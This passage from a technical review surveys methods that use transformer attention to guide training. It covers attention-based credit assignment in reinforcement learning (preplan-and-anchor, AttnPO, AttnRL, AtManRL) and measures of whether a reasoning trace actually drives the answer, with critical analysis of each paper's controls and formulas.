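Herrewijnen and colleagues also computed explanations with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word affects a prediction. The explanations did not reflect the changes in attention.

### Rewarding attention to tokens whose deletion matters

Annotation is expensive, and the words that matter to a person may not be the ones that matter to a model. Liu (2026), in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (a different Liu from the author of *The Readout Shortcut*), uses deletion tests instead. The method, AttCal, treats the attention weights as probabilities for choosing which tokens to delete. It deletes a few tokens and computes the reward

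$$R = \|F(x) - F(x')\| - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \ell(x') - \ell(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is the text after deletion, $F$ is a vector from a small network trained on the task, and $\ell$ is the classification loss. A high reward increases attention to the deleted tokens, so the first term trains the model to attend to tokens that have a large influence on this vector. The second term is there to keep training stable, but it works against the first. Deleting a word that the classification depends on will usually raise the loss, so the penalty tends to fall on the same words that the first term rewards.

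For 100 film-review sentences, the three tokens with the most attention overlapped substantially with the three that annotators chose (0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1). Gains in accuracy were small in the experiment with the best controls, which used the RoBERTa model. Accuracy on news articles was 83.1% at first and 84.8% with AttCal. It was 83.3% with attention-guided deletions but frozen attention parameters, and 82.9% with random deletions. (Another table in the paper gives RoBERTa about 92% on the same dataset, both with and without AttCal.)

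None of these controls trained the attention parameters on the labels alone. AttCal trains the value and output matrices as well as the queries and keys, so some of the improvement may come from training more parameters.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a Qwen3 language model, a student and a frozen teacher. The student gets only a math problem and writes a response. The teacher gets the problem and a verified solution, then processes the student's response without writing its own. The student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities and attention. The teacher also runs in Qwen3's thinking mode, while the student does not.

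The teacher can attend to the solution, but the student can't, so their attention weights cover different sets of tokens. Arib and colleagues drop the teacher's weights on the solution and rescale the rest to sum to one:

$$\tilde{A}^T_t(i) = \frac{A^T_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in V_t} A^T_t(j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{JSD}\big(\tilde{A}^T_t,\ A^S_t\big)$$

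Here $A^T_t$ and $A^S_t$ are the teacher's and student's attention at token *t* of the response, averaged over the heads of the last layer. $V_t$ is the set of tokens the student can attend to, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}$ is the loss on next-token probabilities, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the teacher gives 0.6 of its attention to the solution, 0.3 to a condition in the problem and 0.1 to an earlier step, the student's targets are 0.75 for the condition and 0.25 for the step. These targets can still reflect the solution, because earlier layers have added information from it to the teacher's vectors.

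The table shows average accuracy on four math competitions, with 12 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training | Next-token loss only | Next-token and attention losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.75% | 29.04% | 34.02% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.80% | 42.36% | 50.76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.57% | 49.45% | 55.42% |

Adding the attention loss helped at every model size. The gain over training on next-token probabilities alone was largest for the 4B model, at 8.4 percentage points, partly because training on those probabilities alone made that model worse. Compared with its score before this training, the gain was about 4 points.

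Response length also contributed to the gap between the two versions. During training with only the next-token loss, the 4B model's responses grew from 1,100 to 6,100 tokens and contained more words like "wait" and "maybe". With the attention loss added, they stayed between 1,000 and 1,600 tokens. The main tests cut off each response at about 16,000 tokens. When Arib and colleagues raised the limit to 38,000, the gap narrowed from 8.4 to 5.8 points, so some of the original gap probably came from responses that were cut off. Shorter responses also made training 1.53 times as fast, even with the additional loss term.

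On Qwen3-1.7B, the average score fell as the weight $\lambda$ on the attention loss increased, from 34.02% at 0.5 to 32.85% at 1 and 31.82% at 2. Matching only the last layer worked best, and the score fell to 32.54% when the student matched the last two layers and 31.04% when it matched the last three. Arib and colleagues suggest that attention in the last layer is more closely tied to the next-token prediction. A loss on last-layer attention also trains the earlier layers, because they produce the vectors from which the last layer computes its queries and keys.

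It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from giving the teacher the solution. The student's attention was already very close to the target. For the 4B model, the divergence averaged 0.0055 over the first 20 steps, out of a possible 0.69. Since the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, the attention loss may help partly by keeping the student close to the original model's behavior. A frozen teacher without the solution would be a useful control.

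Training Qwen3-1.7B on the attention loss alone raised its score from 28.75% to 30.97%, which suggests that the target does more than prevent drift. A loss that only kept the model near its starting point should have left the score unchanged. The details of the target may matter less than expected. Arib and colleagues tried moving the teacher's attention from the solution to tokens in the problem, instead of dropping it. The student scored 31.39% when the teacher's own attention determined which tokens received it, and 32.15% when they shuffled those tokens at random.

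### Attention as the policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the set of probabilities from which a model picks its actions. For a language model, these are normally the probabilities of the next token. In *Reinforced Attention Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) treat the attention weights as a second policy. Their evidence comes from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and video as well as text. They expected attention to matter most for such models, which must find the relevant part of a picture before reasoning about it.

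Their method adds a term to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t\,\text{JSD}(p^t_\theta,\ p^t_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here $p^t_{\text{old}}$ is the attention from token *t* to all earlier tokens when the model wrote the response, and $p^t_\theta$ is the current model's attention on the same response. Both are averages over the heads of the last layer. $A_t$ is the advantage of the whole response. The term moves $p^t_\theta$ toward $p^t_{\text{old}}$ when the advantage is positive and away from it when the advantage is negative.

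The divergence term in this objective has an effect only after other parts of the loss have changed the model's attention. Right after the model generates a response, its current and old attention are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are zero, regardless of the advantage. The term therefore does nothing if training makes only one update for each batch of responses.

Suppose the old attention was split evenly between two tokens, and an update has shifted the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The term pulls the weights back toward an even split if the response was correct, but pushes the first weight above 0.6 if it was wrong, even when the second token is the relevant one. The term can preserve attention that accompanied a correct response, but it doesn't indicate where the model should have attended when the response was wrong.

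Li and colleagues also tested a distillation variant, in which a 32-billion-parameter teacher processes the student's responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GKD}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{JSD}(p^t_\theta,\ p^t_\phi)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GKD}}$ trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, and $p^t_\phi$ is the teacher's attention. The teacher and student receive the same input, so their attention covers the same tokens. Their attention differs from the start, so the initial gradient isn't zero. The table shows accuracy on five of the 15 benchmarks.

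| Training | V* (image details) | ChartQA (charts) | LongVideoBench | NExT-QA (video) | Video-MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 73.7% | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 68.6% | 81.7% | 57.9% | 70.7% | 49.7% |
| Reinforced Attention Learning | 73.3% | 86.4% | 60.1% | 74.1% | 48.6% |
| Distillation of next-token probabilities | 68.1% | 81.7% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 47.3% |
| The same, plus attention | 72.3% | 83.6% | 59.7% | 75.3% | 48.5% |

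Reinforced Attention Learning beat GRPO on every benchmark except Video-MMMU, and beat the original model on all 15. GRPO did worse than the original model on six of the eight image benchmarks, so part of the new method's lead over GRPO comes from avoiding those declines. This fits the formula, in which the additional term discourages changes in attention for successful responses.

The researchers also trained a version that answers without reasoning first. It beat GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks, which they take as evidence that the attention term helps. But the GRPO model wrote out its reasoning, so the two models differ in reasoning as well as in the attention term, and reasoning may not help much on these tasks.

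Yang and colleagues tested the same objective on two newer models and found little overall benefit. They call it OPAD and apply it only to attention on the image. Across seven benchmarks, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1 with OPAD and 46.5 with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3 with OPAD and 57.0 with GRPO.

They did find some support for the argument that a loss on attention acts more directly. For each benchmark, they estimated how many of a model's errors it could correct when given an image description from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning generally helped less on benchmarks with many such errors. Increasing the weight of the attention loss consistently reduced this disadvantage, while strengthening two methods that encourage better perception by changing only the rewards or the token updates did not.

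Yang and colleagues attribute the small overall benefit to the target. A response can fail because of a reasoning mistake even though the model attended to the right part of the image, and pushing its attention away would then be harmful. Their alternative, GRAD, samples several responses to each question and trains the below-average ones to copy the attention of the best one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \max(-A_i, 0)\,\text{JSD}(\bar{p}_i,\ \hat{p})$$

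$\mathcal{I}$ is the set of responses with a negative advantage, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average attention of response *i* to each part of the image, and $\hat{p}$ is the average attention of the best response to the same question. The worse a response did, the more strongly the loss pulls its attention toward that of the best response.

GRAD raised the average scores to 49.4 and 59.5, with one training run per model. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of target mattered. In a version for the smaller model that covered attention to text as well as images, copying the best response gave an average of 47.9, while copying a random one gave 45.5, which is lower than GRPO scored without any attention loss.

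## Using attention to decide which tokens to reinforce

Researchers can also use attention to guide reinforcement learning. The methods below use attention weights to decide how much of the reward for a whole response each token or step should receive.

### One advantage for every token

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of Reinforced Attention Learning, analyze a short response to a school math problem. The problem is to find how many jewels Siobhan has, given that she has 2 fewer than Aaron, who has 5 more than half of Raymond's 40. The response calculates that Aaron has 20 + 5 = 25 jewels and Siobhan has 25 − 2 = 23, with phrases such as "Step 1: Determine how many jewels Aaron has" in between.

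With the advantages from the first section's GRPO example, every token of this correct response gets +1.73. The colon after "Step 1" gets as much reinforcement as the minus sign in "25 − 2". Suppose another response adds 2 in the last step and answers 27. All its tokens get −0.58, including those from the correct calculation of Aaron's 25.

Giving every token in a response the same credit adds noise but not systematic error. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every response contains the same correct step, the updates to that step roughly cancel out. The remaining updates reflect the difference between correct and wrong responses, but a model may need many samples for that difference to stand out. *CreditFilter* (2026) describes the difficulty as spreading a single number over thousands of tokens.

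The usual remedy is to multiply the advantage $A$ by a weight $\gamma_t$ for each token, giving $\tilde{A}_t = \gamma_t A$. Because $\gamma_t$ is never negative in these methods, they still reinforce a mistake in a correct response, only less strongly.

### The preplan-and-anchor pattern

Li, Dong and colleagues sort a model's heads by how far back they attend on average. They treat roughly the 30% with the shortest distance as local heads and the 30% with the longest as global heads, then average the attention weights within each group. From these averages they compute two measures:

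$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar\alpha^{\text{loc}}_{ts}\,\min(t-s,\,10), \qquad \text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{t \in T_s} \bar\alpha^{\text{glob}}_{ts}$$

Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) measures how far back token *t* attends on average, counting any distance above 10 as 10. If a token gives 0.5 of its attention to the previous token, 0.3 to one four places back and 0.2 to one fifty places back, its WAAD is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.7. Future attention influence (FAI) measures only attention, despite its name. It is the average attention that token *s* receives from the tokens in $T_s$, which in training are the response tokens 10 to 100 places later.

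WAAD tends to peak where a new phrase begins and to drop within familiar phrases, for example at "way" in "by the way". Li, Dong and colleagues call the token at a peak a preplan token, because the model seems to use earlier text before starting the next step. A token with high FAI often coincides with the preplan token or follows it. They call this second token an anchor, because later tokens keep attending to it. Anchors overlap considerably with the tokens that receiver heads attend to.

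FAI peaks tend to coincide with or immediately follow WAAD peaks, but not in a regular rhythm. In 70 math problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks did so, compared with 36.9% when the positions were random. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40.2% and 30.0%.

To test whether anchors affect the later text, Li, Dong and colleagues replaced single tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. The new continuation's content-word overlap with the original was 0.53 when they replaced high-FAI tokens and 0.63 when they replaced low-FAI tokens. In one example, changing "how much does he spend" to "how long" led the model to answer a different question, while changing "over 30 days" to "in 30 days" changed nothing else. But only the first replacement changed the meaning of the phrase. The comparison would be fairer if the high-FAI and low-FAI replacements changed the meaning equally and occurred equally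 early in the response.

### Three ways to rescale the advantage

Each scheme increases the advantage of selected tokens by up to half and leaves the others unchanged:

- Local-chunk credit gives a weight of 1.5 to the 40% of tokens with the largest change in WAAD between them and the next token.
- Global-anchor credit gives a weight of 1.5 to the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI.
- Coupled rhythm credit starts from the same anchors. If an anchor has low WAAD and closely follows a preplan token, it passes a fraction of its bonus back to that token.

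A selected token's advantage is multiplied by 1.5, so +1.73 becomes +2.60 in a correct response and −0.58 becomes −0.87 in a wrong one. If an anchor shares half its bonus with the preplan token, each gets a weight of 1.25. The bonus is shared because the words before an anchor may make it almost certain, which leaves little for training to change at the anchor itself.

Local-chunk credit is meant to select the first token of a phrase, where WAAD is about to fall. But the formula uses the absolute value of the change in WAAD, so it can also select the last token before a peak, where WAAD is about to rise.

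Fast attention kernels don't store the attention weights, so Li, Dong and colleagues keep a second copy of the model that uses ordinary attention and update it after each training step. This copy processes the prompt and the finished response in one forward pass, and they take the attention weights from five layers in the middle third of the network. This adds only 2.0% to 3.3% to the time of a training step, because one pass over a finished text is much faster than generating it token by token.

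The table shows accuracy (%) for Qwen3-8B-Base with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The random and entropy versions also amplify selected tokens. The random version selects them at random, and the entropy version selects those where the model was uncertain what to write.

| Credit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 9.3 | 7.3 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
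| Random | 8.9 | 8.1 | 60.1 | 77.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 |
| High entropy | 8.7 | 7.7 | 60.4 | 78.0 | 45.6 | 40.1 |
| Local-chunk | 10.1 | 9.3 | 62.9 | 78.4 | 45.9 | 41.3 |
| Global-anchor | 10.8 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 78.9 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Coupled rhythm | 11.4 | 12.3 | 65.4 | 79.7 | 47.0 | 43.2 |

The random version is a control for update size, because giving 40% of the tokens a weight of 1.5 raises the average weight to 1.2, and larger updates alone could improve accuracy. Random amplification hardly helped on these benchmarks, but on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 89.3%. Coupled credit reached 93.5% on those puzzles, so more than half of its gain didn't require attention.

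Amplifying the 40% of tokens with the lowest FAI reduced the average to 33.1%, which is further evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers computed the signal from the attention weights. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO, which uses no attention signal, averaged 37.1%, and coupled credit averaged 39.2%. Coupled credit fell below GRPO, to 36.5%, when the researchers averaged all heads, and to 35.1% when they sampled layers from the whole network. Global-anchor credit fell from 38.2% to 34.8% when FAI included attention from the next few tokens.

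The choice of 40% also makes a surprisingly large difference. With the 8-billion-parameter model, coupled credit averaged 40.6% when it selected 20% of the tokens, 43.2% at 40% and 40.2% at 60%. The tables give only one score per setting, so this sharp peak could be a real effect or random variation between training runs. Li, Dong and colleagues ran these comparisons on the same benchmarks as the main results. If they also used the scores to choose the settings, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

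### AttnPO: less credit for redundant steps

*AttnPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses attention mainly to shorten reasoning. It looks for heads that attend more to essential reasoning steps than to redundant ones when the model writes its final solution.

To find these heads, they took 300 questions that a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters usually answered correctly. They split one correct trace per question into steps, had three language models label each step as essential or redundant, and kept only the labels all three agreed on. For each head, they computed the average attention per token that each step received from the final solution. They then counted how often an essential step scored higher than a redundant one from the same trace. The best head did so for 95% of the pairs, and the best head in a 7-billion-parameter model did so for 96%, but most heads did no better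 than chance.

Models assigned these labels by reading the text, a method that Nikankin and colleagues found to be poor at identifying small sufficient sets of steps. Nie and colleagues also provide some evidence from removing steps. On AIME 2024 problems, removing the lowest-scoring 30% of steps had little effect on the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts, while removing the highest-scoring 30% reduced it.

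AttnPO averages the scores of the three best heads and compares each step's score $S$ with a threshold:

$$S_{\text{base}} = p^2\,\frac{|F|}{|o|}$$

Here $|F|$ is the length of the final solution, $|o|$ is the length of the whole response, and $p$ is the share of sampled responses that were correct. On harder problems, the threshold is lower and fewer steps count as redundant.

The reward is zero for a wrong answer and up to 1 for a correct one, minus a penalty for length. A correct response can therefore have a negative advantage if it is longer than the others. AttnPO changes the credit only in correct responses:

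- If the advantage is positive, redundant steps get less of it. In the smaller model, when every sampled response is correct, the basic weight is $S/S_{\text{base}}$.
- If the advantage is negative, essential steps get a weight of zero, so the penalty falls only on redundant steps.

Suppose a 4,000-token response includes a 400-token solution and all sampled responses are correct. The threshold is 0.1, so a step with a score of 0.04 gets a weight of 0.4. If only half the responses were correct, the threshold would be 0.025 and the same step would count as essential. Nie and colleagues also say that, on harder problems, their method reduces credit by less and later in training, but the printed formulas do the opposite, apparently by mistake.

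The table shows averages over six math benchmarks. TLMRE is an earlier method that uses the same reward but gives every token the same advantage.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 54.5% | 8,005 |
| | TLMRE | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| | AttnPO | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| 7B | None | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| | TLMRE | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| | AttnPO | 73.1% | 2,922 |

Nie and colleagues emphasize that AttnPO made the smaller model 7.3 points more accurate with 61% fewer tokens. But TLMRE, which doesn't use attention, was slightly more accurate. AttnPO's advantage over TLMRE is that it reduced length by a further 23% for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one.

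Even that reduction may not depend on attention. Nie and colleagues varied the number of heads and removed parts of the method, but they did not try reducing the credit of random, late or high-entropy steps. Reducing the credit of every passage that begins with a phrase such as "Wait" might also work, since these phrases became much less frequent during training. This control would be easy to run because their procedure for splitting traces already separates such passages.

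### Choosing where to branch

*Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to choose the points in a response from which to generate new continuations. Its method, AttnRL, builds on TreeRL, which samples six responses to a problem and then generates new continuations from two points in each. A step gets more credit if the continuations that follow it are more often correct.

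TreeRL branches at the tokens with the highest entropy. AttnRL scores each step by the total attention it receives from steps at least four places later, using the head and layer where this total is highest. It then branches at the two earliest steps among the top-scoring 20%. It also uses average attention to decide which easy problems to skip.

| Where a 1.5-billion-parameter model branches | Average accuracy on six math benchmarks |
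|---|---|
| Tokens with the highest entropy (TreeRL) | 55.1% |
| The first two steps | 55.4% |
| Early steps with high attention | 56.3% |
| The same, with AttnRL's other changes to sampling | 57.2% |

Comparing against branching at the first two steps controls for position, which many other studies don't do. Choosing branch points by attention still did better, but only by 0.9 percentage points. Mistakes in the attention signal also do less harm in AttnRL than in the other methods. If a highly attended step doesn't matter, AttnRL wastes some samples, but the results of the continuations still determine the credit.

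Liu and colleagues also zeroed out the attention to one step and found that accuracy fell more for steps in the top 20% than for others. Position could explain some of this difference. Their score adds up attention from all later steps, which favors early steps, and they found that disrupting early steps did more damage.

### From better training to better explanation

Even if reinforcing highly attended tokens improves a model, that doesn't prove those tokens produced its answers. Li, Dong and colleagues write that they do not treat attention maps as unbiased explanations and use them only to locate influential positions. The plain-language summary of *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* for ICML 2026 is less cautious and describes the method as focusing on "the moments that actually matter".

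Without controls, a gain over GRPO shows only that the whole procedure worked better. A random control tests whether the choice of tokens matters, while entropy and position controls test whether attention adds anything to simpler signals. The table shows how many percentage points each attention method gained over these alternatives.

| Method | Over random choice | Over entropy | Over position |
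|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled rhythm credit, Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 2.3 to 3.1 | Not tested |
| AttnRL's choice of branching points | Not tested | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| AttnPO | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The effect of coupled credit could plausibly come from token position instead. Li, Dong and colleagues report that high-FAI tokens become more common toward the final answer, so giving those tokens extra credit also favors later text. They also found that punctuation receives a lot of attention, so some of the extra credit probably goes to commas and line breaks.

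*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports more thorough controls. The study measured attention entropy, which is low when a token's attention is concentrated on a few others and high when it is spread widely. Training on a random 20% of tokens retained 97.8% of the accuracy of training on all of them, so a method can discard most tokens and still do well even if it doesn't identify the ones that matter. In the main comparison, selecting tokens by attention did worse than selecting them at random.

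| Tokens used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 33.7% |
| 20% with the most concentrated attention | 31.7% |
| 20% with the most widely spread attention | 22.1% |
| All, weighted by attention entropy | 37.2% to 37.4% |

Five of the eight runs with widely spread attention collapsed. The successful method kept all the tokens but emphasized those with concentrated attention early in training and those with widely spread attention later. The gain of about three points was several times the variation between repeated runs and nearly the same whether the weights came from a shallow, middle or deep layer. Training only on the first part of each response largely failed, and attention entropy was only weakly correlated with uncertainty about the next token (−0.19). These results are good evidence that attention entropy contains information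 useful for training. The researchers could keep the schedule but shuffle the weights among the tokens to isolate the role of attention entropy in the weighted version.

Other signals can produce similar gains. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, call attention an unreliable indicator of causal effect and weight tokens by a gradient-based saliency score instead. Their method beat GRPO by an average of 3.6 points across five models, although their main comparison has no random control either. Li, Dong and colleagues tested a different gradient method and found it worse than attention (40.0% against 43.2%). The two studies used different training data, so they don't show which signal is better. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is a useful model for such comparisons. It uses the gap between the two most likely next tokens as its signal,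 keeps the average advantage unchanged, and estimates uncertainty from 16 training runs.

Even a performance gain in a well-controlled experiment wouldn't show that attention measures a token's influence on the answer, because influential tokens can be poor targets for training. After "Aaron has 20 + 5 =", the model is almost certain to write "25". The final answer depends on that number, but reinforcement can hardly make it more likely. Reinforcement can do more to change the probability of a less certain token, such as the first word of a new approach, even if the model would often have reached the same answer without it. Testing whether the credited tokens also influence the answer would require removing or altering them and comparing the effect with that of changing other tokens at similar positions.

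## Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

A model can answer directly from the prompt, no matter how well training distributes credit among its reasoning tokens. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to depend on their reasoning, either by rewarding traces that influence the answer or by blocking the direct path from prompt to answer during training.

### What outcome rewards leave out

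A reward for correct answers is the same whether the trace produced the answer or merely came before it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how training with this reward affects the trace. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and problems that a program can score. To measure the trace's influence, they cut it off after each token *k*, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its original answer ($p_k$) with the probability given the whole trace ($p_T$):

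$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JSD}(p_k,\ p_T)$$

Here *T* is the number of reasoning tokens, CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence treats each probability as a yes-or-no distribution. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 before it starts reasoning and that probability never changes, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until it jumps to 0.95 at the last token, CIR is about 0.43, where the maximum is 0.69.

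A separate sufficiency score tests whether the trace makes sense on its own. The researchers deleted the final answer from the trace and asked another model to supply it, once with the original question and once without. The trace passes if both replies agree.

Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

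Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this worked better than training with reasoning by about 5 percentage points. On the other tasks, training with reasoning worked better by 18 points. A low CIR therefore often meant that the model didn't need to reason. This isn't a fault in itself, but it means that someone can't check the model's work by reading the trace.

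Long prompts may make the shortcut stronger. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed AttnRL) studied agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment such as a simulated household. An agent's prompt contains the task, its recent actions and the latest observation, and is often much longer than its reasoning trace. The researchers compared the actions a model chose after reasoning with those it chose when forced to act immediately.

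Both kinds of action improved at about the same rate during training. Reasoning helped throughout, but its advantage didn't grow, so much of the improvement came from predicting the action directly from the prompt. Later versions of the model were also less likely to change their action when the researchers replaced the trace with one from another problem. This result is harder to interpret, because a better model should ignore an irrelevant trace.

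Liu and colleagues suggest that attention helps to cause this. The gradient that reaches a token's value vector from the loss on an action token is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_{ti}\,\delta_t$$

where $\alpha_{ti}$ is the attention weight from action token *t* to token *i*, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output. Tokens that receive more attention therefore get more of the training signal by this route. About 80% of the attention from action tokens went to the prompt, and so did 73% to 85% of the gradient.

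These are totals, so a long prompt can have a large share of the attention even if each of its tokens matters little. Some of the attention probably also goes to a sink at the start of the prompt. Liu and colleagues reply that length is part of the prompt's advantage. They also tested math and exam questions with short prompts, where the model's actions with and without reasoning did not become more alike during training. That fits their explanation, although the tasks differed in more than prompt length.

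To fix this, they dropped the loss on the action tokens in a random 30% of training examples and trained only on the trace in those examples. With reinforcement learning, the success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 44% to 52% for Qwen3-4B and from 86% to 89% for Qwen3-8B. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) goes further by blocking the gradient from all answer tokens. It covers reinforcement learning without known correct answers, where a model can otherwise earn reward by making a common answer more likely regardless of the question.

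### AtManRL: a reward computed from an attention mask

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to compute a reward for the reasoning trace. It builds on AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. AtManRL instead suppresses attention to every reasoning token at once and learns which tokens need their attention restored for the model to produce the answer.

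After the model has written a trace and an answer, AtManRL adds a negative number to each attention score directed at a reasoning token. There is one such number for each pair of positions, and together they form the mask. Every number starts at −0.4, and the program multiplies it by 10 before adding it, so each score initially falls by 4. This shrinks the token's exponential in the softmax to about 2% of its original size. With the model itself frozen, 200 optimization steps then adjust the mask to make the answer probable again, without letting any number rise above zero. (Because AtManRL adds to the scores, it avoids AtMan's problem of strengthening tokens with negative scores.)

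The printed reward divides each number in the mask by its starting value and takes an average:

$$\hat{H}_{wv} = \frac{H_{wv}}{c}, \qquad R_v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_v|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{I}_v}\hat{H}_{wv}$$

Here $H_{wv}$ is the number added to the score from position *w* to reasoning token *v*, $c$ is −0.4, and $\mathcal{I}_v$ is the set of positions that can attend to *v*. The reward for the trace is the average over all the reasoning tokens.

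Suppose a trace has only two tokens, "25" and "so", and the answer depends on "25". The optimization fully restores "25", raising its number to 0, and leaves "so" at −0.4. Dividing both numbers by −0.4 gives 0 for "25" and 1 for "so", so the reward is 0.5. The reward would be 0 if the answer depended on both tokens and 1 if it depended on neither.

The printed formula therefore gives the highest reward to a trace that the answer doesn't use. Höth and colleagues describe the opposite, a reward for "how strongly the reasoning tokens must be re-enabled". Subtracting the printed value from 1 would make the formula match their description. Their results also fit the corrected version better, because it favors removing words the answer doesn't need, whereas the printed version favors adding them. The error may be only in the paper, but the paper doesn't show which version they ran.

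The total reward is the sum of this value and an outcome reward, which is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With the corrected sign, a wrong answer that depended on every reasoning token would score 0, the same as a correct answer that depended on none.

Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and MMLU and compared it with the same model trained on the outcome reward alone.

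| | GSM8K, outcome only | GSM8K, AtManRL | MMLU, outcome only | MMLU, AtManRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per trace | 186.6 | 104.4 | 240.0 | 129.5 |
| Solved in at least one of four attempts | 90.0% | 89.6% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Share of numbers | 11.4% | 16.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Share of common function words | 28.8% | 21.6% | 38.5% | 37.5% |

Traces became 44% shorter on GSM8K and 46% shorter on MMLU, with almost no change in the share of problems solved. A problem counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, so accuracy in single attempts could still have fallen somewhat.

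On GSM8K, the model mostly cut words rather than numbers. A typical trace went from about 21 numbers to 18, while its function words fell from about 54 to 23. On MMLU, the mix of words hardly changed, so there is little sign that the model removed unhelpful tokens selectively. Höth and colleagues did not compare AtManRL with a simple length penalty, which can also shorten traces considerably without using attention.

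They also did not measure faithfulness, although they named the reward after it, and they leave that test to future work. They consider influence on the answer necessary for a trace to be faithful, but not sufficient. The mask is also an imperfect measure of influence, because the optimizer, AdamW, scales each number's step by the usual size of its own gradient, so a token with a weak but steady effect can recover about as quickly as one with a strong effect.

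Höth and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may also discourage self-correction. It counts only what is needed to produce the answer tokens, so it could treat a phrase such as "Wait, let me rethink" as filler.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They start from the idea that information in the prompt *P* should reach the answer *A* through the trace *C*. A faithful trace then has three properties:

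- **Sufficiency:** The trace is enough to determine the answer, so the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness:** To someone who has the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** Changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose a prompt contains the hint "A Stanford professor guessed 24", and the model answers 24. If the reasoning in the trace leads to 20 and the hint is never mentioned, the trace is incomplete, because the reason for answering 24 is only in the prompt. If the trace contains arithmetic that leads to 24, it is sufficient, but it may be unnecessary, since the model might have copied the hint regardless of what was in the trace.

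Jia and colleagues estimate these properties using entropy, attention masking and gradients. For the gradient measures, they compute the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to each token's input vector, take its length, and calculate what share of the total length comes from the prompt or the trace.

| Property | Entropy or masking measure | Gradient measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Another model's uncertainty about the answer when it has only the trace (lower is better) | None |
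| Completeness | Change in the answer's probabilities when answer tokens can't attend to the prompt (lower is better) | Share of the gradient on the prompt (lower is better) |
| Necessity | Change in the answer's probabilities when answer tokens can't attend to the trace (higher is better) | Share of the gradient on the trace (higher is better) |

The masking measures express the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. To check all the measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA questions and kept the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. They used four language models to classify whether each trace mentioned the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4% of these cases, and those of a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

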